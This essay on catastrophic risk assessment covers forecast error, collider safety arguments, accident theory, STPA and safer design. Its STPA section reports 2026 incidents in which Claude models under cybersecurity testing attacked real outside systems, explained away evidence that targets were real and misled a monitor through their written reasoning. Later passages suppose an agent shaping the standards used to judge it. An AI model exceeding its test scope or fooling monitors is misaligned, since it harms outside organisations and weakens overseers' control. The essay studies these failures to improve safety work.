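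Another reader of the essay pointed out that a government needs to know how much a particular measure would reduce the risk, which it cannot work out from an overall probability of doom. With AI there isn't even a clear baseline, because companies already work on making their products controllable. Forecasters can partly address this problem by estimating the risk with and without a specific measure, but those estimates are no easier to check.

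Karger advises trying a decision with both groups' figures to see whether it changes. The economist Matt Clancy did this when studying whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers, and the choice of forecasts made a large difference. For other decisions it may matter less. A measure that cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth would save an expected 24 million of the world's 8 billion people on the experts' estimate and 3 million on the superforecasters'. An inexpensive safeguard would be worthwhile on either estimate. If the true risk were one in a million, which no forecaster's record can rule out, the same measure would save an expected 800 people.

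## Allowing for errors in the risk assessment itself

Forecasters' track records can't show whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion, but scientists can sometimes calculate risks this small from physical laws and observations. These calculations can contain mistakes. If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion but has a one-in-1,000 chance of being seriously wrong, a reader has little reason to be a billion to one sure that the event won't happen. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) expresses this as a formula and applies it to the safety reports on particle colliders.

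### From one in a billion to one in a million

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that a report's argument is sound. The report can give only the probability of *X* if *A* is true. The reader needs the overall probability:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe very unlikely, again one in 1,000. The overall probability is then:

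0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the result would hardly change if the reported figure were one in a trillion.

With the same assumptions, a reported risk of 1% would stay at almost exactly 1%. When an argument is this reliable, the correction therefore matters mainly for very low probabilities. Models of catastrophes caused by AI are much less reliable. If such a model gives a 5% risk but has a 50% chance of being badly wrong, the overall risk is 3% for someone who would have estimated 1% without the model, and 12.5% for someone who would have estimated 20%.

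To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers. Journals retract about six papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Retraction rates underestimate how many papers are seriously flawed, because many such papers are never retracted. But physics may be less prone to error than medicine, and some flaws don't affect a paper's conclusion. One in 1,000 is reasonable only as a starting point.

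### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds. In estimating whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is the law of gravity. The model applies the theory to this asteroid, and specifies where it is and which other bodies to include. The calculation turns the model into a probability. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose:

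*P*(*A*) = *P*(theory adequate) × *P*(model adequate, given the theory) × *P*(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He worked out how long the planet would have taken to cool and got 20 to 40 million years, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within. A calculation error destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Even in hospitals, where lives depend on the answer, staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are more careful, but probably not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations.

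Their example of a model error is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons and reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. The fallout irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

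The usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, is that Bravo's designers ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this is false. Scientists did raise their estimate of one key lithium-7 reaction more than sixfold in the months after the test, which probably made the explanation convincing. But when Bates and Chadwick simulated the explosion with modern Los Alamos software, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and a colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with separate software. They suspect some other fault, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real cause may never be known. Bravo is still a clear case of experts misjudging a dangerous experiment by a factor of about two, most likely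 because of a faulty model, but even specialists at Los Alamos accepted a wrong account of the fault for decades.

### A cipher that passed two years of review

A more recent example comes from cryptography. HAWK is a method for producing digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message. It was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026)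 reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published it.

HAWK hides a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it for an attack. They had not settled whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice, and Mythos Preview found one. The general theory of lattices was unaffected, but the designers had wrongly assumed that this particular lattice was safe, which is a model error in Ord and colleagues' terms.

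Human experts could have found the flaw. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the HAWK designer Leo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human reached similar results later the same week. The two years without a successful attack were weaker evidence of security than they seemed, because they included these near misses. HAWK's failure is also weak evidence of how often published physics is wrong, because its designers had deliberately accepted some risk for efficiency and the purpose of the review was to find schemes that fail. An earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

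Computer-checked proofs can remove some of these errors. A program such as Lean verifies that every step of a proof follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. This eliminates almost all mistakes of calculation and logic in the parts of an argument that people can write as mathematics. The program cannot verify that the assumptions are true of the world, or that the model includes every process that matters. For example, a checked proof that HAWK is secure if its lattice problem is hard would still be valid, even though the problem was easier than the designers believed.

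Suppose an argument has a one in 1,000 chance of a calculation error, a one in 1,000 chance of a model error, and a one in 10,000 chance of a theory error. The chance of at least one error is about 0.21%. Eliminating calculation errors reduces it to 0.11%, which is still about a million times larger than a reported risk of one in a billion.

### What cosmic rays say about colliders

In 1999, the Brookhaven laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Some people feared that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle made of the two kinds of quark in ordinary matter plus a third, the strange quark. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth.

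The standard reply is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, already produce such collisions when they hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, which have survived. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) considered a later and more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. They calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to running the LHC's whole planned programme about 100,000 times.

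The comparison has a weakness because the Moon's survival might provide no evidence about slow strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, whatever it creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light, but two beams that collide head-on can create something almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break up in its first collision with a nucleus, while a slow one might survive and begin to grow.

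Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. A few of these collisions are nearly head-on. Any strangelets they made would be slow, and would drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars. A strangelet would convert its star into strange matter, releasing at least as much energy as a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per 1,000 years in a typical galaxy, so such events must be rare. Dar and colleagues concluded that a RHIC collision has less than a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet. With 20 billion collisions a year, the risk is below two in a billion a year.

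They added that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this does not follow. At two in a billion a year, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in 500 million years would be about 63%. Kent also stressed that the two-in-a-billion figure is the largest risk the observations allow, not an estimate of the actual risk. Dar and colleagues applied the same method to the LHC's planned collisions of lead nuclei and got a limit about 50,000 times weaker, or roughly one in 10,000 a year. They recommended finding better arguments for that machine.

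Brookhaven's review made a similar mistake. According to Kent, the first version described a limit of about one in 10,000 over ten years of operation as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers removed such comments and relied on their theoretical arguments. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that at least one does is about 0.3%. Suppose the risk would be only one in a million a year if the argument were flawed. The possibility of error would then add a risk of about three in a billion a year, which is more than the reported limit. Physicists had overlooked one problem, the observer selection effect, which Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for in 2005, after RHIC had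 been running for five years.

However, the case for RHIC's safety had other support besides those 30 steps. The Brookhaven review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, lists several conditions that would all have to hold for strangelets to be dangerous. For example, very small strangelets would have to last long enough to do harm, and their stable form would have to be negatively charged, whereas theory suggests a positive charge. These reasons to doubt the danger would remain even if the supernova calculation were wrong.

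### Three arguments about black holes

The reasons for thinking that colliders could not make a dangerous black hole changed several times. Johnson (2017) traces the history in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole at all. In 2001, theorists showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. A 2003 CERN report relied on Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes are expected to evaporate, but in 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it.

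Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, combined several arguments, so that the case for safety would survive the failure of any one:

1. Tiny black holes should decay almost instantly. Hawking's calculation implies this, and so does a more general principle of quantum mechanics, that whatever ordinary particles can create can also decay back into them.
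2. If they did not decay, most would start with an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both still exist.
3. If they were stable and also lost their charge, they could pass through the Earth and the Sun, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Either the black holes would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun dies, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old.

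The third argument covers every size of extra dimension that Giddings and Mangano considered. If gravity returns to its normal behaviour at a distance of 20 nanometres or less, growth is too slow to matter. If it does so at a distance above about 1.5 nanometres, the survival of dense stars rules out the danger. The two ranges overlap. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

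The first two arguments support each other unusually well because an error that defeats the first makes the second more likely to hold, whereas in a common-cause failure one error defeats both. A black hole would lose its charge by a process that relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. If that physics is right, black holes evaporate, and if it is wrong, they probably keep their charge and the second argument applies.

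A new collider still needs its own safety analysis. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeats the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy.

### Objections to the correction

Errors can make a risk look too high as well as too low. Five weeks after Bravo, another American bomb produced only 0.11 megatons instead of the expected one. But allowing for error usually raises a very small reported probability, because almost any figure a reader might assign if the argument behind it fails will be higher. A reported probability of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by far more. For a catastrophe reported as 99.9% certain, the correction would usually be downward. The case for raising a small figure is weaker when that figure is a cautious upper limit, as in the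 RHIC papers, because the true risk may be far below it even after adding something for error.

Some critics say that the argument forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so the chance that *not* dropping the pencil would destroy the world seems just as large, and the two cancel out. With colliders, however, physicists had proposed specific mechanisms for disaster. This distinction is sensible, but people can disagree about when a mechanism is plausible enough to count. How much weight to give tiny probabilities of vast harm depends on values as well as evidence.

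The argument also applies to itself, as Ord and colleagues accept. They suppose a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. In their example, the overall probability is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times the reported figure.

A more serious difficulty is that the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument is a guess. The table changes only this probability and keeps the other numbers from the first example.

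| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The formula therefore cannot produce a trustworthy estimate. Ord and colleagues used it in reverse, to work out what someone would have to believe to accept a risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

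That may be too pessimistic. A flaw in an argument for safety only returns readers to what they would have believed without the argument, which for most speculative disasters is a very low probability. The flaws that physicists found in the collider reports did not reverse the conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit, for instance, was less than one in a trillion a year. However, a conclusion that holds through every change in the reasons for it is less reassuring if the people looking for reasons already believed it. Johnson quotes John Ellis, who co-wrote the 2008 report and later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", though Ellis also thought people were entitled to see the arguments.

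### Making errors less likely

The most direct way to find mistakes in a calculation is to have other people repeat it. This works best when they use separate tools, as the two weapons laboratories did for Bravo. But people who repeat a calculation from the same model will repeat its omissions. In 2007 a magnet unit for the LHC burst during a test because its designers and four engineering reviews had missed what the director of the laboratory that built it called a "very simple balance of forces".

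Different arguments for the same conclusion can protect against errors in a model or theory, but they help much less if a single flaw could invalidate them all. Reviewers should therefore look for shared assumptions before multiplying together the probabilities that each argument is wrong. Where a model also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, they can compare those predictions with the accident record.

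Ord and colleagues also recommend using two teams. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, a red team tries to show that the danger is real, and the two criticise each other's work over several rounds. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. That seems optimistic, because reviewers in the same field have so much in common. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 LHC report worked in CERN's theory division. Kent wants reviewers with no stake in the experiment, but according to CERN about half the world's particle physicists do research there, and many of the rest know them.

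HAWK's review came closer to a real contest, because anyone could try to break the scheme and had a reason to. AI may make such contests cheaper. During the search that broke HAWK, one AI agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work, which suggests that several attempts are better than one. Checking the results can take longer than finding them. Mythos Preview took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key. An argument that a catastrophe will not happen can't be tested this way, so reviewers have to check it step by step.

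## Finding hazards in interacting systems and organisations

Reviewers can check every step of a safety argument and still miss a hazard that the argument leaves out. Fault trees are prone to such omissions because they trace accidents back to failures, and some accidents happen while every part works as specified.

Investigators attributed the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to an accident of this kind. The lander's software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground, but the sensors also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded during descent. Engineers knew about the false signal, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, and the programmers had started the software early to even out the processor's load. The false signal therefore caused the software to shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. *STPA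 Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) also describes a more mundane case in Washington state, where a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars travelling by ferry, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) therefore distinguishes a reliable part, which does what its specification requires, from a safe system, which avoids unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning people nearby. Backup parts improve reliability but may not improve safety. For example, a second set of sensors on the lander's legs would probably have sent the same false signal.

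### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such accidents after Three Mile Island. He argued that two features make a technology dangerous. The first is complex interactions, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, in which one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in. In a system with both, small faults will sooner or later combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the results "normal accidents", meaning inevitable in such a system, even if rare. He wrote of Three Mile Island, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

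Perrow also doubted that extra safeguards would help much, because each one adds complexity and can encourage people to take risks. Before Challenger's last flight, managers came to believe that the Shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the main O-ring failed, partly because there was a backup ring. The main ring then failed, which caused the backup to fail too.

Other researchers replied that some organisations do dangerous work for decades with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, which they called high-reliability organisations. They found deep technical knowledge, constant attention to small failures, and duplicated checks. They also found that these organisations let the people on the spot make decisions, so that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can call off a landing.

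Leveson and colleagues criticise both sides. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining ranks lower on both features but has a long record of deaths. Perrow conceded that he might have judged how tightly coupled some industries were partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

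The researchers on the other side picked organisations that already had good records, so they could not tell whether the practices they saw caused those records. Those organisations also had unusual advantages. Their technology changed slowly, and the carriers operated in peacetime, when officers could cancel flights in bad weather. Air traffic control is designed to keep aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake, so it is not tightly coupled. An AI developer releasing a new model every few months in competition with others has few of these advantages.

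### Safety as a control problem

Leveson argues that accidents are not inevitable in any industry, because engineers can choose how complex and tightly coupled to make each design. She treats safety as a matter of control, in which a controller (a person, a computer program or a regulator) has to keep the system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The controller issues commands, receives feedback, and acts on its "process model", its picture of what is going on. Accidents can follow when that picture is wrong, when feedback is late or missing, or when two controllers issue conflicting commands.

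A flight simulator at the University of Graz illustrates the difference this makes. Its pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in real aircraft did not. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator didn't give pilots this feedback, so they kept braking harder and longer than they needed to. Someone looking for a faulty part might have missed this and fitted stronger pedals or blamed the pilots.

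System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure based on this view. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause each one.

### STPA applied to a test that reached the internet

The 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems are a useful worked example because most of the failures were in the arrangements around the models. The company Irregular had built the tests for Anthropic. In each test, a model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's prompts said that the model had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.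 The analysis below is simplified and benefits from hindsight.

**Losses and hazards.** The main loss to prevent is harm to people or organisations not involved in the test. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Designers should be able to control it, and its description should not name a cause. "A model under test can attack systems outside the test" is a suitable description, but "the network is misconfigured" would be too narrow. In the separate AISI incident, the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Analysts who looked only for misconfigured networks would have missed this case.

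Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that a model under test must not be able to attack outside systems. A second constraint is that if a model does attack an outside system, someone must detect the attack and stop the run.

Analysts next draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. Anthropic and Irregular are at the top. Between them, they choose the tests, write the prompts, set the network access, and can stop a run. They get feedback from transcripts and network logs. The AI model is below them and is also a controller, because it sends commands to machines and reads the replies.

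Anthropic was wrong about the network and repeated the error in its prompt to the model. The diagram alone shows that neither company had feedback that would have corrected the error before a run began. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

**Unsafe control actions.** For each command in the diagram, analysts ask whether it could be unsafe in four ways.

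| How control can be unsafe | Example from these tests |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that is needed | The testers do not block internet access before a run |
| Somebody gives a command that creates the hazard | The testers start a run on an open network, without the safeguards that released models have |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The testers order a stop only after the model has broken into an outside system |
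| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The testers let a run continue after the model has left the test network |

Each entry includes the circumstances that make the action unsafe, such as starting a run on an open network, which would be safe on a closed one. Analysts also list an unsafe action even if another safeguard might prevent the harm, since that safeguard could fail.

In the last step, analysts identify **loss scenarios** by working out why each unsafe action might occur and why a safe command might have no effect. They find the organisational failures at this step.

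Some of Irregular's tests need internet access to be realistic, so an open network did not look like an obvious fault. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company and its customers need a clearer way to agree on each test's set-up and assumptions. Time was also short, as Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests that includes thousands of simulations.

One fictional target shared its name with a real website. Irregular normally checks for such matches but missed this one, and a single check goes out of date as people register new domain names. According to Irregular, the instructions gave the target's addresses inside the simulated network. Anthropic says that its prompts set no limits on where to search. These accounts are compatible, because telling a model where to look does not forbid it to look elsewhere.

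It was also hard for the testers to notice that anything was wrong. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks even when the test is going as planned. Irregular reports that fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. One incident from January was not discovered until August.

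Irregular's other customers were exposed to the same mistakes. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that one of the models involved came from OpenAI. A shared supplier can be a common cause of failure for several developers.

### Why closing the network was not the whole answer

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they had been given a false picture, which in STPA's terms is a flaw in their process model. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in one transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change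 the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A false picture therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour. The way the model chose its actions was also at fault, and correcting the prompt would not fix that.

The September assessment traces part of the problem to a training decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on exercises designed to teach it appropriate boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these exercises out of the second version's training, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that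 probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

The model's error could also have carried over to a monitoring system. When Anthropic later ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

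In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to protect its systems and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But it says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Each of these decisions looks defensible on its own. Leveson and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where the people who designed the ship, planned the harbour and scheduled the traffic did not know how their choices would interact.

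Anthropic's new rules for outside testers resemble the constraints an STPA would produce. Testers must verify the network settings before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model goes beyond its scope. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, instead of "You do not have internet access", which would then be false.

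An STPA carried out in 2025 might well have identified an open network as a danger, since network access is an obvious thing to check in a hacking test. Analysts would have been less likely to foresee a model explaining away evidence that its targets were real and misleading a monitor in the process.

### Borrowing techniques from other industries

STPA is one of many techniques that AI developers could borrow. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) started from an international standard on risk assessment and added popular methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They left out methods for checking the reliability of hardware or of people doing routine tasks, and gave each of the remaining ten one of three grades.

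| Technique | What assessors do | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort risks into categories, which can reveal gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collect and combine expert forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Risk matrices | Rank risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |
| Scenario analysis | Imagine future developments and look for dangers in them | Recommended |
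| Fishbone method | Work back from a risk by repeatedly asking why it might occur | Recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draw the links between causes and consequences | Recommended |
| Bow tie analysis | Map the causes and effects of an event, with the controls on each side | Recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how events affect one another's likelihood | Encouraged |
| STPA | Look for ways that controls could fail to have the desired effect | Encouraged |
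| Checklists | Answer standard questions before routine decisions | Encouraged |

They considered fault trees and event trees too simple to give deep insight into AI catastrophes on their own. They recommended combining several techniques, starting before a model is trained, and making sure the results affect decisions. They also stressed that these techniques do not replace testing models for dangerous abilities.

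STPA's low grade is questionable. Delphi panels and risk matrices are easy to adopt, but they mostly help people judge risks that somebody has already named. A developer that used only these methods could have ranked "model escapes from a test" correctly without noticing that it and its contractor understood the test setup differently.

### Analysing an AI developer's own safeguards

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI. A 2025 analysis by Simon Mylius focused on the loss of a developer's confidential information. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer might lose control of its own code and computers. It applies three methods to a model of a generic company whose staff use an AI agent to write software.

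The first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, looks for gaps in a system's intended design. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to developers' published safety policies and the relevant laws, and listed about 50 points to resolve. The documents named no person or team responsible for four important tasks. One of these was deciding whether to pause or restrict a model, although the documents did name someone who could widen its use. Companies may have filled these gaps internally, but outsiders cannot check.

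In the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues identified six losses and eight hazards. One unsafe control action was ordering the shutdown of an AI agent only after it had done harm. The warning might reach the safety team late because it was waiting in a queue, or the team might recognise the danger at once but have to follow a slow approval procedure. In both cases, every part could be working as designed. The published material implied a monitoring delay of about 30 minutes, which may be far too long for an agent that acts in seconds.

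With the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, analysts examine how ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause an accident. Over several months, managers might grant more exceptions to the rules, remove alarms that had never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent produced more and more code. Each change would be reasonable, but all of them would result from the same pressure for productivity, and together they would weaken several safeguards. The agent could also gradually shape the standards people use to judge it, because it would write more of the tests and documentation.

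These findings are possibilities, since Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents and could not observe how any company works. They accept that other analysts might draw a different control structure and find different hazards. The third method also assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job, so it does not cover an AI agent that deliberately evades its safeguards.

The effort STPA requires depends heavily on the level of detail. Carlucci and colleagues limited their analysis to three controllers because a full model of a developer's reviews, permissions and monitoring would have been too dense to interpret. They used an AI model to draft and group the loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas say that in comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, with much less time and money. But they are leading advocates of the method, and a longer list of scenarios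 does not necessarily prevent more accidents, because somebody still has to work through it and decide what to fix.

STPA does not help much with that decision because it gives no probabilities. As a worst-case method, it treats unlikely and likely sequences the same way. Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank their hazards because they had no data on how often the relevant events occur. A developer can sometimes act without such figures, for instance by closing a network that nobody needs, but choosing between two expensive safeguards is harder without them.

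### Hazards that nobody has listed

STPA also cannot show that its list is complete. Leveson and Thomas hold that the four kinds of unsafe control action cover every possibility, but this applies only to commands that the analysts have included in their diagram. If the analysts leave out a contractor, they will not ask what the contractor might do wrong. The scenarios are even more open-ended. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write them, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

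Colleagues often have the same blind spots. *Organizing for Reliability* quotes the sociologist Barry Turner's half-serious remark that organisations coordinate by persuading their decision-makers to neglect the same things. Bringing in outsiders can help, and comparing their list of hazards with the insiders' gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose two teams work separately, each finds 20 hazards, and 10 appear on both lists. Each team has found half of the other's hazards, which suggests that it found about half of all there are. That puts the total at about 40, of which the teams have found 30 between them and missed about 10. Astronomers estimate the number of undiscovered asteroids in much the same way. The method is less reliable for hazards, because people with similar backgrounds may overlook the same ones. If the teams think alike, their lists will overlap more and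 the estimate of missing hazards will be too low.

Horizon scanning searches for hazards outside the organisation. A group regularly reviews research papers, patents and news for early signs of change, then selects the few that deserve closer study. This can reveal a new laboratory technique years before anyone could misuse it, but only if the technique leaves public traces and somebody recognises what they mean.

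Scenario writers start from a possible development and work out what might follow. A scenario can combine things that specialists usually study separately, such as a software fault, a panicking government and a shortage of spare parts. It can also mislead, because added detail tends to make a scenario more convincing even though it makes that exact sequence of events less likely.

A proposal known as "dark speculation" would pair people who write scenarios of AI catastrophes with insurance underwriters, who would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The writers would describe events that appear in no record of past claims, and the underwriters would press them for enough detail to price each scenario, such as what fails first and who could still intervene. This division of work would also let writers keep ideas that seem improbable, while preventing them from judging the probability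 of their own scenarios.

Underwriters who insure houses against hurricanes can consult decades of records on storms and claims. For an AI catastrophe, they would have to rely on judgement, and their figures would need the same scrutiny as any other expert's. Their estimate of the total risk would also leave out any catastrophe they had not thought of.

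## Reducing risk through safer design and layers of protection

Safety engineers have a standard order of preference for dealing with a hazard. Their first choice is to remove it, followed by replacing it with something safer, putting barriers around it, and, last, relying on people to follow procedures.

### Why engineers remove hazards first

Suppose a factory uses a toxic gas to make a pesticide. The owners could switch to a process that never produces the gas, or replace the gas with a less toxic chemical. If they keep it, they could install double-walled tanks and equipment to neutralise leaks. As a last resort, they could train staff to watch the gauges and practise evacuations. Each later option depends on more things working on the day of the accident.

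In December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank's refrigeration was off, the flare for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber could not neutralise enough of it. The gas killed thousands of people. The plant did not need to store so much methyl isocyanate, because manufacturers can use the chemical almost as soon as they make it. Six years before the accident, "What you don't have, can't leak", an article by the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, had argued for keeping smaller stocks of hazardous chemicals.

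A replacement can bring a new hazard. In the 1930s, manufacturers began replacing the toxic or flammable gases in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which do not burn and are far less poisonous. In the 1970s, chemists realised that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light.

The same order of preference applies to global hazards. Vaccination campaigns had removed smallpox from the human population by 1980, although two laboratories still keep the virus. Removing the disease protects people better than treating each outbreak. A laboratory studying influenza could substitute a strain that cannot spread between people. Deflecting an asteroid is the nearest equivalent to removing the hazard.

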